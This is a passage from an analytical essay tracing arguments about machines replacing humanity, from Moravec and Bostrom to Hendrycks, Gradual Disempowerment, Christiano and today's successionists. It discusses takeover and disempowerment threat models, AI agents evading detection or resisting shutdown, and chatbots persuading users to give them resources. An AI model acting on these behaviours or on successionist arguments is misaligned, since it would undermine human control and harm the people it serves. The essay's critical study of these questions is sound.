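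Bostrom doubted that the law would protect people's property for ever. Powerful competitors might take it in a coup, or more quietly, by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. But he also gave a reason why the less efficient side might survive an open struggle. Unlike plants competing for light, these competitors could form alliances, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they would never switch sides. Some of the weaker side could then end up in the winning coalition with their safety guaranteed.

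Moravec expected the fastest growth in the asteroids and on the Moon, where people have little use for the land. That would ease competition with people somewhat, but not for long if the machines kept doubling. Eight billion machines weighing 100 kilograms each, and doubling in number every two years, would outweigh the Earth in 86 years. Bostrom pointed out that even colonists spreading at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than such a population would grow.

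### Rules that bind everyone

Moravec considered only two ways of stopping. One country could stop alone and lose, or, "by some evil and unlikely miracle", all of humanity could stop and eventually die out. He left out a world that keeps developing technology under rules that bind everybody. Such a world could still deflect an asteroid, so his sixth premise is not an argument against it.

Bostrom took this possibility seriously because he feared what competition might do even to our own descendants. In one of his scenarios, uploaded people go further than those in Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* and hire outside modules even to make their decisions, until there may be no conscious being left. In another, the minds remain conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. He predicted neither outcome, but argued that people have no good reason to rule them out, because play and consciousness may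 have been useful to our ancestors only under conditions that will not last.

Bostrom, like Hanson, expected minds that could copy themselves to adapt quickly to this sort of selection. People seem to have largely resisted it, since a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating sperm, and very few do. But Bostrom thought this showed only that human desires had not yet caught up with modern conditions.

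He thought a ban on creating ruthless competitors would come too late, because some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up all leisure to get ahead. He proposed changing the incentives instead, for example by taxing that way of life and subsidising minds that make time for love, jokes and games.

A country that accepts slower growth in order to look after its people will lose ground if its rivals do not do the same. Suppose two countries start equal, and the one that shows restraint grows by 8 per cent a year while the other grows by 10. After 50 years the slower country's share of their joint output has fallen from a half to about 29 per cent, although it is 47 times as rich as when it began. Whether that is a disaster depends on what the rival does with its lead. The decline would be far steeper if restraint slowed growth by ten percentage points instead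 of two, and Moravec never estimated the size of the effect.

Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could control evolution in the long run. He was already using the word on the extropians' list in November 1998, though he admitted that he was still looking for a good definition. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control things like taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code whose followers favour one another so strongly that everybody else finds it worthwhile to join. It need not have a single mind or interfere much in daily life.

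Bostrom stated the danger of a singleton plainly: "All the eggs are in one basket." When an ordinary state goes bad, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or show its citizens a better way to live. Nobody could do any of this to a singleton, and with good enough surveillance a cruel one might last forever. A singleton could stop harmful competition only by being too strong for anyone to challenge, which would also make its mistakes very hard to correct. Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form eventually, but he treated whether anyone should promote one now as a separate question. A treaty that covered only the most dangerous AI would be less powerful and less frightening, but it might also be less durable.

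### How a forecast comes to look inevitable

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) ask why so many people feel sure that AI will transform society whatever anyone does. They trace this certainty to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal output. Adams later extended the law to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

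Later writers did much the same with computer chips, treating a measured trend in one technology as a case of a general law and extending the law indefinitely. Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so that the total keeps growing exponentially. His most persistent critic, Theodore Modis, replies that the total will level off too. In 2005 Modis himself expected internet use to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90.

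Fisher and Severini also cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so steady progress needs more and more researchers. This counts against Moravec's second premise as long as the researchers are human. Machine researchers that doubled in number every two years would easily make up for the decline.

The argument from competition is better than these extrapolations because it includes a cause. Fisher and Severini credit Vinge with noticing it first, in 1993, though Moravec had used it fifteen years earlier. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who believes human-level AI is certain to arrive has a strong reason to build it before somebody else does. They conclude that if it does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

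This is right about the race to build better machines, where companies spend enormous sums on results they can only hope for. It is less convincing about the use of machines that already exist. A manager can decide to replace a call centre with software by comparing what each costs, without any view about where history is heading. Moravec's third premise depends on decisions of that kind, and doubts about inevitability would do little to change them.

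### The argument returns as a warning

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, uses competition to argue that people should start resisting replacement, whereas Moravec had used it to tell them to stop. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Members of a population must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems meet them because they differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt whichever work best.

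Hendrycks applies Moravec's question about which societies would spread to AI systems. In one of his examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The agents with the looser rule have more options and will sometimes earn more. If they start as 1 per cent of all agents and each leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others do, they will make up half of all agents after about 48 generations. Forty-eight human generations would take more than a thousand years, but software goes through versions much faster. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour systems that are hard to switch off, because people will remove the ones that are easier to switch off.

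He also describes a war in which commanders are certain they will lose unless they give their AI weapons more freedom, which they think carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them. Each side might reasonably accept that risk. If both do, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19 per cent.

One weakness is how broadly Hendrycks uses the word "selfish". He applies it to any behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, with or without intent, and says that an AI that takes over somebody's job often qualifies. Washing machines that replaced laundresses would also qualify. With a definition this broad, it is almost true by definition that selection favours selfish AI. The claim that selection favours systems that deceive people and seize power is much more alarming and needs separate evidence.

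Selection by customers can also favour good behaviour. Farmers bred cattle to be docile, and a company that catches its AI agent lying may not buy from the same developer again. Hendrycks answers that buyers reward whatever looks useful to them, and a system cleverer than its buyers can look better than it is. Which point matters more in a given trade depends on how well customers can check the work.

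Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would band together against any system that tried to seize power. He admits that it would be useless if one system were stronger than all the rest combined, and catastrophic if the group turned on people. In the end, he wants companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure itself.

### Losing influence without a takeover

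Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *Gradual Disempowerment*, without assuming that any machine is selfish or disobedient. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot run without people. They think most of us underestimate the second reason because nobody has ever seen these institutions run without people.

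In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them educated and employed. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did the work, earned the taxable profits and guarded the streets, the government would lose these reasons to care what people want. Creeds also depend on people. One that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but machines could keep a creed going after it stopped doing people any good.

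Firms and states would hand over control because those that insisted on human supervision would lose to those that did not. A remedy for people's loss of economic power can also weaken them politically. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could keep buying things, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues also supply the premise missing from Moravec's argument. In their milder outcome, people stay rich while their share of economic power shrinks. In the worse outcome, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

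Kulveit and colleagues draw some of their evidence about governments from states that live on oil revenue, which tend to listen less to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the need that produced them. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory, since no state needs their labour, yet politicians court them eagerly. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norwegians and pensioners are protected minorities in a world that still depends on human work, because Norway has allies and trading partners full of workers, and most workers hope to become pensioners.

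Another objection is that obedient machines would leave their human owners in charge. Inequality would be grave, but humanity would not have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems would do too much, too quickly, for owners to supervise. They also cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not starve, however, so the comparison supports only the milder outcome, in which people lose power but survive.

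*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weak point because AI needs chip factories, power stations and willing investors, and a country where most people had lost their incomes might not keep all of these going. Unrest could halt the process, or it could lead frightened governments to hand over control faster.

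Researchers also disagree about whether competition between states must hurt their citizens. David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, held a workshop on such questions in July 2025. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Morgan MacInnes argued there that technological competition can push states to reduce their citizens' protections. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which states can go on protecting their citizens under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. The two-state case resembles the current situation in that American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading AI models. Even so, Duvenaud said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible future in which advanced AI exists and human interests still count.

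### Asking for a slower race

In 2026 some of the competitors began asking for restraint. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as did Elon Musk.

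Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would make the leading companies assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The law would also let the government block risky training and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

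These appeals count against the idea that competitors never want to slow down. We would also expect them from people caught in a race, because a company whose nearest rival is three months behind would lose almost all its lead by waiting 90 days alone, but no company loses its place if everyone waits. But asking for such a rule is much easier than obeying it, and in early December 2026 the plan was still a proposal.

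David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies were trying to use regulation for their own benefit. The charge has some force against compulsory testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one, but less against the waiting period, which would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models.

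The harder problem is getting other countries to agree. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a restriction costs, the harder people will try to get round it. If only some countries adopt it, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least say. Hendrycks is more hopeful, noting that rival governments have signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Those treaties show that Moravec's "miracle" sometimes happens on a small scale. But a government that gives up nerve gas loses no tax revenue, and inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing.

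Even a rule that everyone obeyed would slow the process more than it changed its direction. Suppose that pacing made the machines in the earlier example double every three years instead of every two. After 20 years they would have increased about 100-fold instead of 1,024-fold, and there would be about 120 people for every 10,000 machines instead of 12. The machines would still reach the 1,024-fold increase, but ten years later. People could use those ten years to settle who will own the machines and who will own the land and energy they need.

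## Would it be bad if machines replaced people?

People could also use those ten years to ask whether replacement would be a loss. The writers of the 1970s to 1990s disagreed about this partly because they wanted different things to survive. There are at least four:

- human beings, meaning the people now alive and their descendants
- human culture, meaning the knowledge, art and habits that people hand on
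- conscious experience of any kind, whoever or whatever has it
- human control, meaning people's power to decide what happens next

A future can keep some of these and lose the others. Three of the futures in this table come from the 1970s to 1990s, and the other two cover cases that those three leave out.

| Future | Human beings | Human culture | Conscious experience | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
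| Moravec's nature preserve | Survive | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Good's zombie world, if the machines kept our records | Lost | Survives as records | Lost | Lost |
| Hanson's economy of copied people | Survive on the margins | Survives in part | Survives | Passes mostly to copies of a few people |
| Happy machines that know nothing of us | Lost | Lost | Survives | Lost |
| Machines that stay obedient | Survive | Survives | Survives | Survives, at least for the owners |

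Moravec cared most about culture. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that what awaits us "is not oblivion", and in the next sentence described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The two sentences are consistent only if what matters about humanity is what it passes on. Good cared about experience, so he thought a world of unconscious machines would be pointless. He also cared about control and wanted the machines to serve people. Weizenbaum thought the loss would be the people themselves, and he wanted people to keep making certain decisions no matter how well a machine could make them.

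The extropians wanted to survive in person. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* sums up their creed as the belief that we should settle space and "create or become" posthuman minds. Becoming such a mind might let a person survive, if Penrose was wrong about uploading, but creating one would only produce someone else.

Jastrow doesn't fit any of this well. He wanted intelligence to keep rising and didn't mind that the silicon beings would lack human emotions. The young Yudkowsky valued whatever turned out to be right, and none of the four for its own sake. In reply, Bostrom appealed to the interests of living people who wanted to stay alive.

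Critics of Moravec's *Mind Children* could be equally angry for different reasons. Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, profiled Moravec for *Wired* as a man who found replacement both inevitable and desirable. According to a passage in Elon University's archive of predictions, Weizenbaum called the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and Penrose's review was hostile too. If an experiment had then proved that the machines would be conscious, it would have undermined much of Penrose's case but almost none of Weizenbaum's, because the people would still be gone. For the same reason, Moravec's promise that the machines would preserve everything important did not answer Weizenbaum's objection.

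### Machines as children

Moravec has compared intelligent machines to children for nearly forty years. In another excerpt in the Elon University archive, he told Platt that the world is "a bit screwed up" and that we can build "new children who are properly suited for the new conditions". *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports an interview with him at 77. He said that no species lasts forever, and that replacement by AI is a natural change of generations and not an evil. But he allowed that it might end in a conflict like that of Oedipus, who killed his father.

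He also admitted that he had been wrong to expect people to write advanced AI as a set of modules, each programmed for its task. Neural networks instead develop their abilities from data, so he said people cannot fully control them and will have to make way regardless. He still seems to compare AI to a child who inherits from its parents, but no longer to one they bring up.

The comparison of machines to children has more in its favour now than it had in 1988, because language models learn from human writing and so absorb our culture more directly than the household robots Moravec had in mind. Parents usually hope their children will surpass them, and they put up with opinions they find strange. Few people think earlier generations, such as the Victorians, should have had a veto over how we live.

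The view of machines as our heirs assumes that they will have decent values. In September 2025, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award that year, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as "our offspring" and be proud of them, or to be horrified. Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter, because Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. He suggested that people treat AI as sensible parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its career. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values. Patel said he didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Patel's argument is stronger, since parents have always taught honesty without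 first settling what morality is.

In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a less flattering comparison, between AI and companies. People also create companies and supply them with human knowledge and staff, yet hardly anyone would be glad to see an automated PepsiCo spread through the galaxy maximising something like profit. Christiano thought neither comparison was accurate. But an AI system that a company trains to do profitable work has something in common with both.

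Moravec's comparison of machines to children also assumes that living people consent to being replaced. Children take over from their parents because old people die, and they would die whether or not they had children. Moravec's machines would arrive while people were still healthy and had human children of their own. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes this objection in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) to successionism, the present-day view that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to give it to machines instead are force and trickery.

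### A rich society with nobody in it

Children can also enjoy what they inherit, but machine successors might not be conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society far more complex and technologically advanced than ours that contained no conscious beings, and nobody whose welfare mattered. He called it "a Disneyland without children". Its output could double every year, and it would look successful in economic accounts. Bostrom's phrase also suggests comparing this society with the children who might have lived there, which is a harsher comparison than with Good's wretched societies.

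As with Moravec's surgical patient, people could not rule this out from the machines' own reports. If people handed the world over to machines and were wrong about this, nobody would be left to notice.

Being conscious isn't enough to make machines good heirs either. Christiano distinguished whether an AI can suffer, and so ought to be treated well, from whether it wants things that we would be glad to see happen. He thought that its wants matter far more for the distant future, since a powerful AI could devote whole galaxies to satisfying them. Compassionate people might wrongly infer "we should be happy with whatever it does" from "we should care about its welfare". This especially worried him because companies will be able to design AIs to look sympathetic, and anybody who resists the appeal will look like a monster. He granted that people can also be terrible to creatures that deserve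 their sympathy.

He then asked which AIs people could reasonably trust with the universe, even if they were not trying to do what people wanted. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI 100, a good successor has to be worth more than 90. When he forced himself to guess, he thought that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover a quarter of the value that people lose by failing to align it. He added that further thought could move this estimate to zero or above 90 per cent.

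Readers raised two objections to this setup. The first was that if we approve of everything an AI does, it is effectively aligned. This is mostly a dispute about words, because Christiano used "aligned" for an AI that is trying to do what its operators want. The second, more serious objection was that an AI indifferent to suffering might build huge numbers of workers that could feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to direct them, and that this would be worse than extinction.

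Christiano's argument that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors begins with the golden rule. Suppose people simulated the evolution of life until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then gave that civilisation control of the real world. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would lose one home and gain another, and none would have to take the 10 per cent risk of extinction. A ruthless civilisation could cheat by accepting another's world and keeping its own. The simulators would therefore check that the simulated civilisation would make the same offer to others, subject to the same check. Even a selfish civilisation has some reason to cooperate, because it might itself be inside such a test.

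Christiano called this "completely insane" and didn't propose that anyone try it. One reader doubted that people could predict how aliens would behave, and thought that doing so might be about as hard as alignment. Even if the argument works, it applies to beings with an evolutionary and social history much like ours and has little bearing on a neural network that a company has trained to be useful.

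*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) replies to Christiano and takes the opposing side. It traces much of the pessimism about unaligned AI to the stereotype of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The evidence for this is weak, a poll on Twitter, but the complaint is reasonable, because a model trained on human writing is unlikely to have goals drawn at random from all possible goals.

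Christiano still thought people should try to build aligned AI, since people who keep control can hand it over later, while those who give it up probably can't get it back. Invented numbers can illustrate the value of waiting. Suppose a human future is worth 100, a good machine civilisation 1,000 and a bad one nothing, and the machines have a 60 per cent chance of being good. Handing over control immediately has an expected value of 600. Finding out first whether the machines are good raises it to 640, because people keep their 100 if the machines are bad. Waiting is therefore better unless it brings more than about a 6 per cent chance of losing everything. If a bad machine civilisation would be full of suffering, and so worth less than nothing, people should accept a larger risk to wait. But the calculation assumes that people could find out whether the machines were good, and would hand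 over control if they were.

### The revival

Moravec's position has since gained new defenders. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing advanced AI as fast as possible. He wrote that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The researcher Andrew Critch named the position successionism.

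Sutton is the most distinguished scientist among them. He told Patel that succession is inevitable, and gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four and still wanted to know what kind of succession it would be. Sutton gave separate reasons for welcoming it. He described the universe as passing from dust through four great stages: stars, planets, life, and now designed beings. Living things reproduce without understanding what they make, so parents can produce an intelligent child but cannot explain the child's intelligence. But we will understand minds that we design, he argued, and can therefore change them deliberately. In *The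 future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton asks people to embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

This describes a bridge or an aeroplane well but fits present-day AI poorly, because developers can copy a neural network perfectly and still not know how it works. By Sutton's own test, such a network belongs with living things. Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human data, which would not obviously make it easier to understand.

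His moral case is stronger. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He also told Patel that most people have never had much influence over who controls nations or atom bombs, that humanity's record is far from perfect, and that we should avoid feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first". Patel replied that a Russian tired of the tsar in the 1900s had every reason to want change, but would still have been wise to ask what kind of change before supporting it.

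Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. This concession is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable. If nobody can speak for humanity, humanity can't consent as a whole, so each person has to be free to refuse. Those who refuse will need protection from beings that are cleverer than they are and that, by his fourth premise, will gain power.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to organise the movement. In June 2025 he held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a San Francisco mansion. About 100 guests came, according to a *Wired* report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted. There he argued that the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so wise that we would want it to "determine the future path of life itself". A second symposium followed in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's reporter found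 staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience, along with people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy.

In New York, Faggella began his case with the idea that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He described humanity as a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and said there may be better torches. If a machine could carry the flame much further, and have experiences that we can't imagine, he thought it would be small-minded to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he spoke to Koetsier of simulating "a trillion years of vastly expansive post-human bliss".

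The argument is strong against anyone who thinks that only members of our species can matter. Most people believe that a dog's pain counts for something, and would think the same of a friendly alien's. If happiness matters wherever it occurs, then it matters that a machine civilisation could contain far more of it than a human one. Because the argument is about conscious experience, anyone who accepts it should reject Bostrom's empty society as firmly as Good would have. But Faggella's examples of the bliss were Shakespeare writing his best sonnet, falling in love and eating ice cream. People can already judge that these are good, but they have no way to check the experiences beyond human imagination that the argument depends on.

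Faggella doesn't want just any AI to take over. He told *Wired* that his group was for "the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", as Tangermann reports in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*. On the pace of progress, he is closer to many alignment researchers than to Verdon. Others at the New York meeting were less selective. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AIs had trained on human text and the human spirit would live on in them. This is the argument from culture that Moravec made in *Mind Children* thirty-seven years earlier, and it would apply equally to a machine that felt nothing.

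### How many people think this?

The evidence on how many people would welcome AI replacing humanity is mostly impressions, and they conflict. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* calls the idea of replacing our species with separate AIs "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley. It cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out people. An October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes a niche position with influential believers. Vox also considers the idea influential, but says most people are definitely not okay with human extinction.

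None of this evidence comes from a survey, so it can't show how common these views are. Lanier may remember the people who alarmed him better than the ones who didn't. The symposia show that a hundred people will attend an event about the end of humanity, but not that they all favour it. One of the New York speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

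Successionists are also hard to count because the label covers several opinions. Sutton's version of succession includes augmented humans, and some of the New York guests were transhumanists who hoped to preserve humanity in some form. A person who expects machines to take over may also dread it. Outright successionists are probably a small minority, but some of them have unusual influence over what gets built.

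### Why builders might find it attractive

Kulveit tries to explain why the idea would appeal to that minority in particular. People who build advanced AI mostly know the argument that it might end badly for humanity, and they keep building it. They also want to think of themselves as good. Even those who don't expect a catastrophe may be sad that machines will surpass the abilities they are proudest of. An idea that relieves this discomfort will tend to spread among them whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves nearly all of it, because it lets them believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side, and that the future will be good.

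Kulveit argues that successionism draws on existing ideas, found in complaints about human cruelty, the moral campaigns against racism and the mistreatment of animals, and Moravec's talk of "mind children". He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but says that most of his essay is about why it spreads.

One reader objected that it's bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. This is fair, since believing that one is saving the world from extinction is also flattering. Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about the spread of ideas about doom, and accepted that he could have used several examples.

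Kulveit's explanation also doesn't fit the idea's history well. Jastrow welcomed a silicon successor in 1978, though he was an astronomer and wasn't building one that he might feel guilty about. Builders' discomfort may explain why the idea is spreading now, but not where the idea came from. Kulveit does establish that, like a tobacco company's confidence in cigarettes, an AI researcher's enthusiasm for succession is weak evidence in its favour.

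The best of his direct arguments, which are in an appendix, is that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then write as though this supported the kind we are likely to get if nobody intervenes. He also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for moral insight. Some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and nobody takes this as proof that ChatGPT should be in charge.

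### Losing control and losing everyone

In 2026 the blog No Set Gauge began a four-part series against successionism by distinguishing two versions of it. The first holds that humans should no longer steer the future, and the second that a world in which only machines have experiences could be as good as ours or better. Someone can accept part of the first without accepting the second. For example, a government might replace officials with incorruptible AI systems, which the blog's author finds entirely reasonable. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, went much further the same year in a guest essay for the research group Forethought. He argued that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and change their values accordingly. That would end human control over the things that matter most without requiring anyone to die.

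The No Set Gauge essay makes its main argument with a parable. A man is enjoying a walk in a forest when someone offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that are greener and have more birdsong. The man says he likes real plants and, when asked why, mentions the smell, the insects and the rustling. The other person replies that the plastic version can have more of each. The author thinks this goes wrong because no list captures everything the man values, and the replacement will lack whatever the list leaves out. Definitions of value in scientific language fail in a similar way. For example, if complexity is what matters, then the best possible universe by one standard mathematical measure is random noise.

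Several readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that making the replacement plastic assumes that it is worse, and described a forest that would be better, with redwood-sized trees, glowing mushrooms, walkways between the branches and no mosquitoes. Loggers have already cut down 96 per cent of the old redwood forest on America's west coast, so anyone who insists on the present forest is defending what the loggers left. This strong reply shows that the parable can't rule out every successor. But the improved forest is attractive because it pleases people who love forests. By the same standard, a successor would have to be one that people could look at and prefer, and they would have to agree before it took over.

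The essay recommends "a certain territoriality", meaning that people may defend their own place in the world without proving that they deserve it. The same reader saw that this permission has no natural limit. The founders of an AI company could claim it for their business, and the AIs could claim it for themselves. Adding a rule against taking what belongs to others would forbid a violent takeover, but it would do much less to prevent a gradual one in which nobody breaks a law.

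Another reader rejected the word "us". He felt no closer to a human civilisation 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of machines, and expected neither to be especially like him. When someone asked whether he would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot, he answered that he wasn't planning to have children and that today's robots aren't generally superior to babies. His indifference seems sincere, and it may be common among people who think about the very distant future. But it has little bearing on the next few decades, because the people machines might replace in that time include everyone he knows.

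The hardest objection for defenders of human control came from a reader who asked what would happen if AIs could suffer. Keeping humans in charge might then mean enormous misery for minds that had no say. Christiano's distinction partly answers this, since people can owe a creature good treatment without owing it control of the universe. But subjects without power have usually had to rely on their rulers' kindness, and humans have not been reliably kind to animals. Anyone who wants humans to keep control permanently should be reluctant to build machines that can suffer.

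In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery argues for human beings on the grounds that she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family. She doesn't claim that value requires biology, which she agrees would be hard to justify. She would not let anyone sterilise her relatives so that smarter and kinder people could take their place. She could accept very gradual change in which each generation approved of the next, which is how she thinks our ancestors became human. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which apes farm llamas for meat until the llamas grow clever and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over the planet.

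A commenter replied that he also has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He is right that an instinct can't justify itself, but people suppress that urge because acting on it injures somebody. Preferring one's own children injures nobody unless it leads to mistreating someone else's. Panickssery's preference would be a poor excuse for abusing conscious machines that already existed, but it is a much better reason not to build a replacement, because a machine that is never built can't be wronged.

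Faggella would say that the universe still loses all the happiness that machine would have had. Philosophers have long disputed whether this counts as a loss. On the total view, the best future is the one with the most happiness, whether it belongs to people who already exist or to minds that somebody could create. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The person-affecting view has well-known difficulties. For example, it is hard to explain on this view why we should avoid a climate policy that makes life miserable for people who would otherwise never have been born. But people can reject Faggella's conclusion without adopting the person-affecting view if they think, as most people do, that ending the lives of people who want to go on living is worse than failing to create minds that would have been happy.

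## Which ideas reached the alignment field, and how one can tell

Faggella and Sutton defend a position that Moravec had set out by 1988. Most alignment researchers reject it but may still have taken other ideas from him, Vinge or Weizenbaum. Resemblance alone doesn't show that they did, because people often arrive at the same idea independently.

### Evidence of influence

Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to check, though people cite works they never used and forget to cite works that shaped their thinking. If two people belonged to the same group, one had the chance to learn from the other. Some thinkers say where they got an idea, as Yudkowsky did when he described finding Vinge in a library book, but memories are unreliable. An unusual word or detail that two people share is also evidence, because they are unlikely to have come up with it separately.

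The word *wireheading* comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, where a wirehead is an addict who runs an electric current into the pleasure centre of his own brain. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI*, listed one of Niven's stories and used the word for an AI that tampers with itself to register success without achieving anything. Fifteen years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it in discussing a cleaning robot that might switch off its own camera to avoid seeing any mess. The paper also named Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as a place where people had studied the problem. It is very unlikely that engineers thinking about cleaning robots would have invented the same word independently.

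Close agreement can also come from a common source. In 1994 two computer scientists, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, proposed turning Asimov's rule against harming humans into something a planning program could follow. They didn't need Vinge or the extropians for that, because Asimov was widely read. Similarly, a researcher who agrees with Vinge about self-improving machines may have got the idea from Good. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues traced the intelligence explosion to Good's 1965 paper and treated "singularity" as a later name for it.

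The other rival explanation is independent rediscovery, which seems to have been common. In 1966, a writer named Cade argued that nations would have to let intelligent machines govern them or submit to nations that already had. *AI Risk & Opportunity* places this argument beside D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, which appeared the same year, so neither is likely to have copied the other.

It is easy to mistake a resemblance between ideas for evidence of influence. The same timeline lists John von Neumann, a founder of computing, as a precursor of Good, because he said in 1949 that machines building more complex machines could become "explosive". pedrochaves, in *History of AI Risk Thought*, a summary based on Muehlhauser's work, goes further, saying that Good based his work on von Neumann's. Good could have read a related lecture that von Neumann published in 1951. But the lectures containing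 the word "explosive" were not published until 1966, a year after Good's paper, so he would have had to hear about them some other way.

### What three works cite

*Creating Friendly AI* shows how misleading a count of citations can be. The reference list, which comes from a later edition of the 2001 work, does not include Jastrow, Moravec, Weizenbaum or Vinge. Yet Vinge's influence is plain elsewhere in the book. Yudkowsky recommended Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* in the reading list and credited him in the glossary with the word "Power" for the most capable kind of mind. Yudkowsky also repeated Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhuman minds, including the comparison with a dog, but wrote in the glossary entry only that people commonly make this distinction. In a footnote to the same entry, he admitted that he couldn't recall who had suggested another set of definitions.

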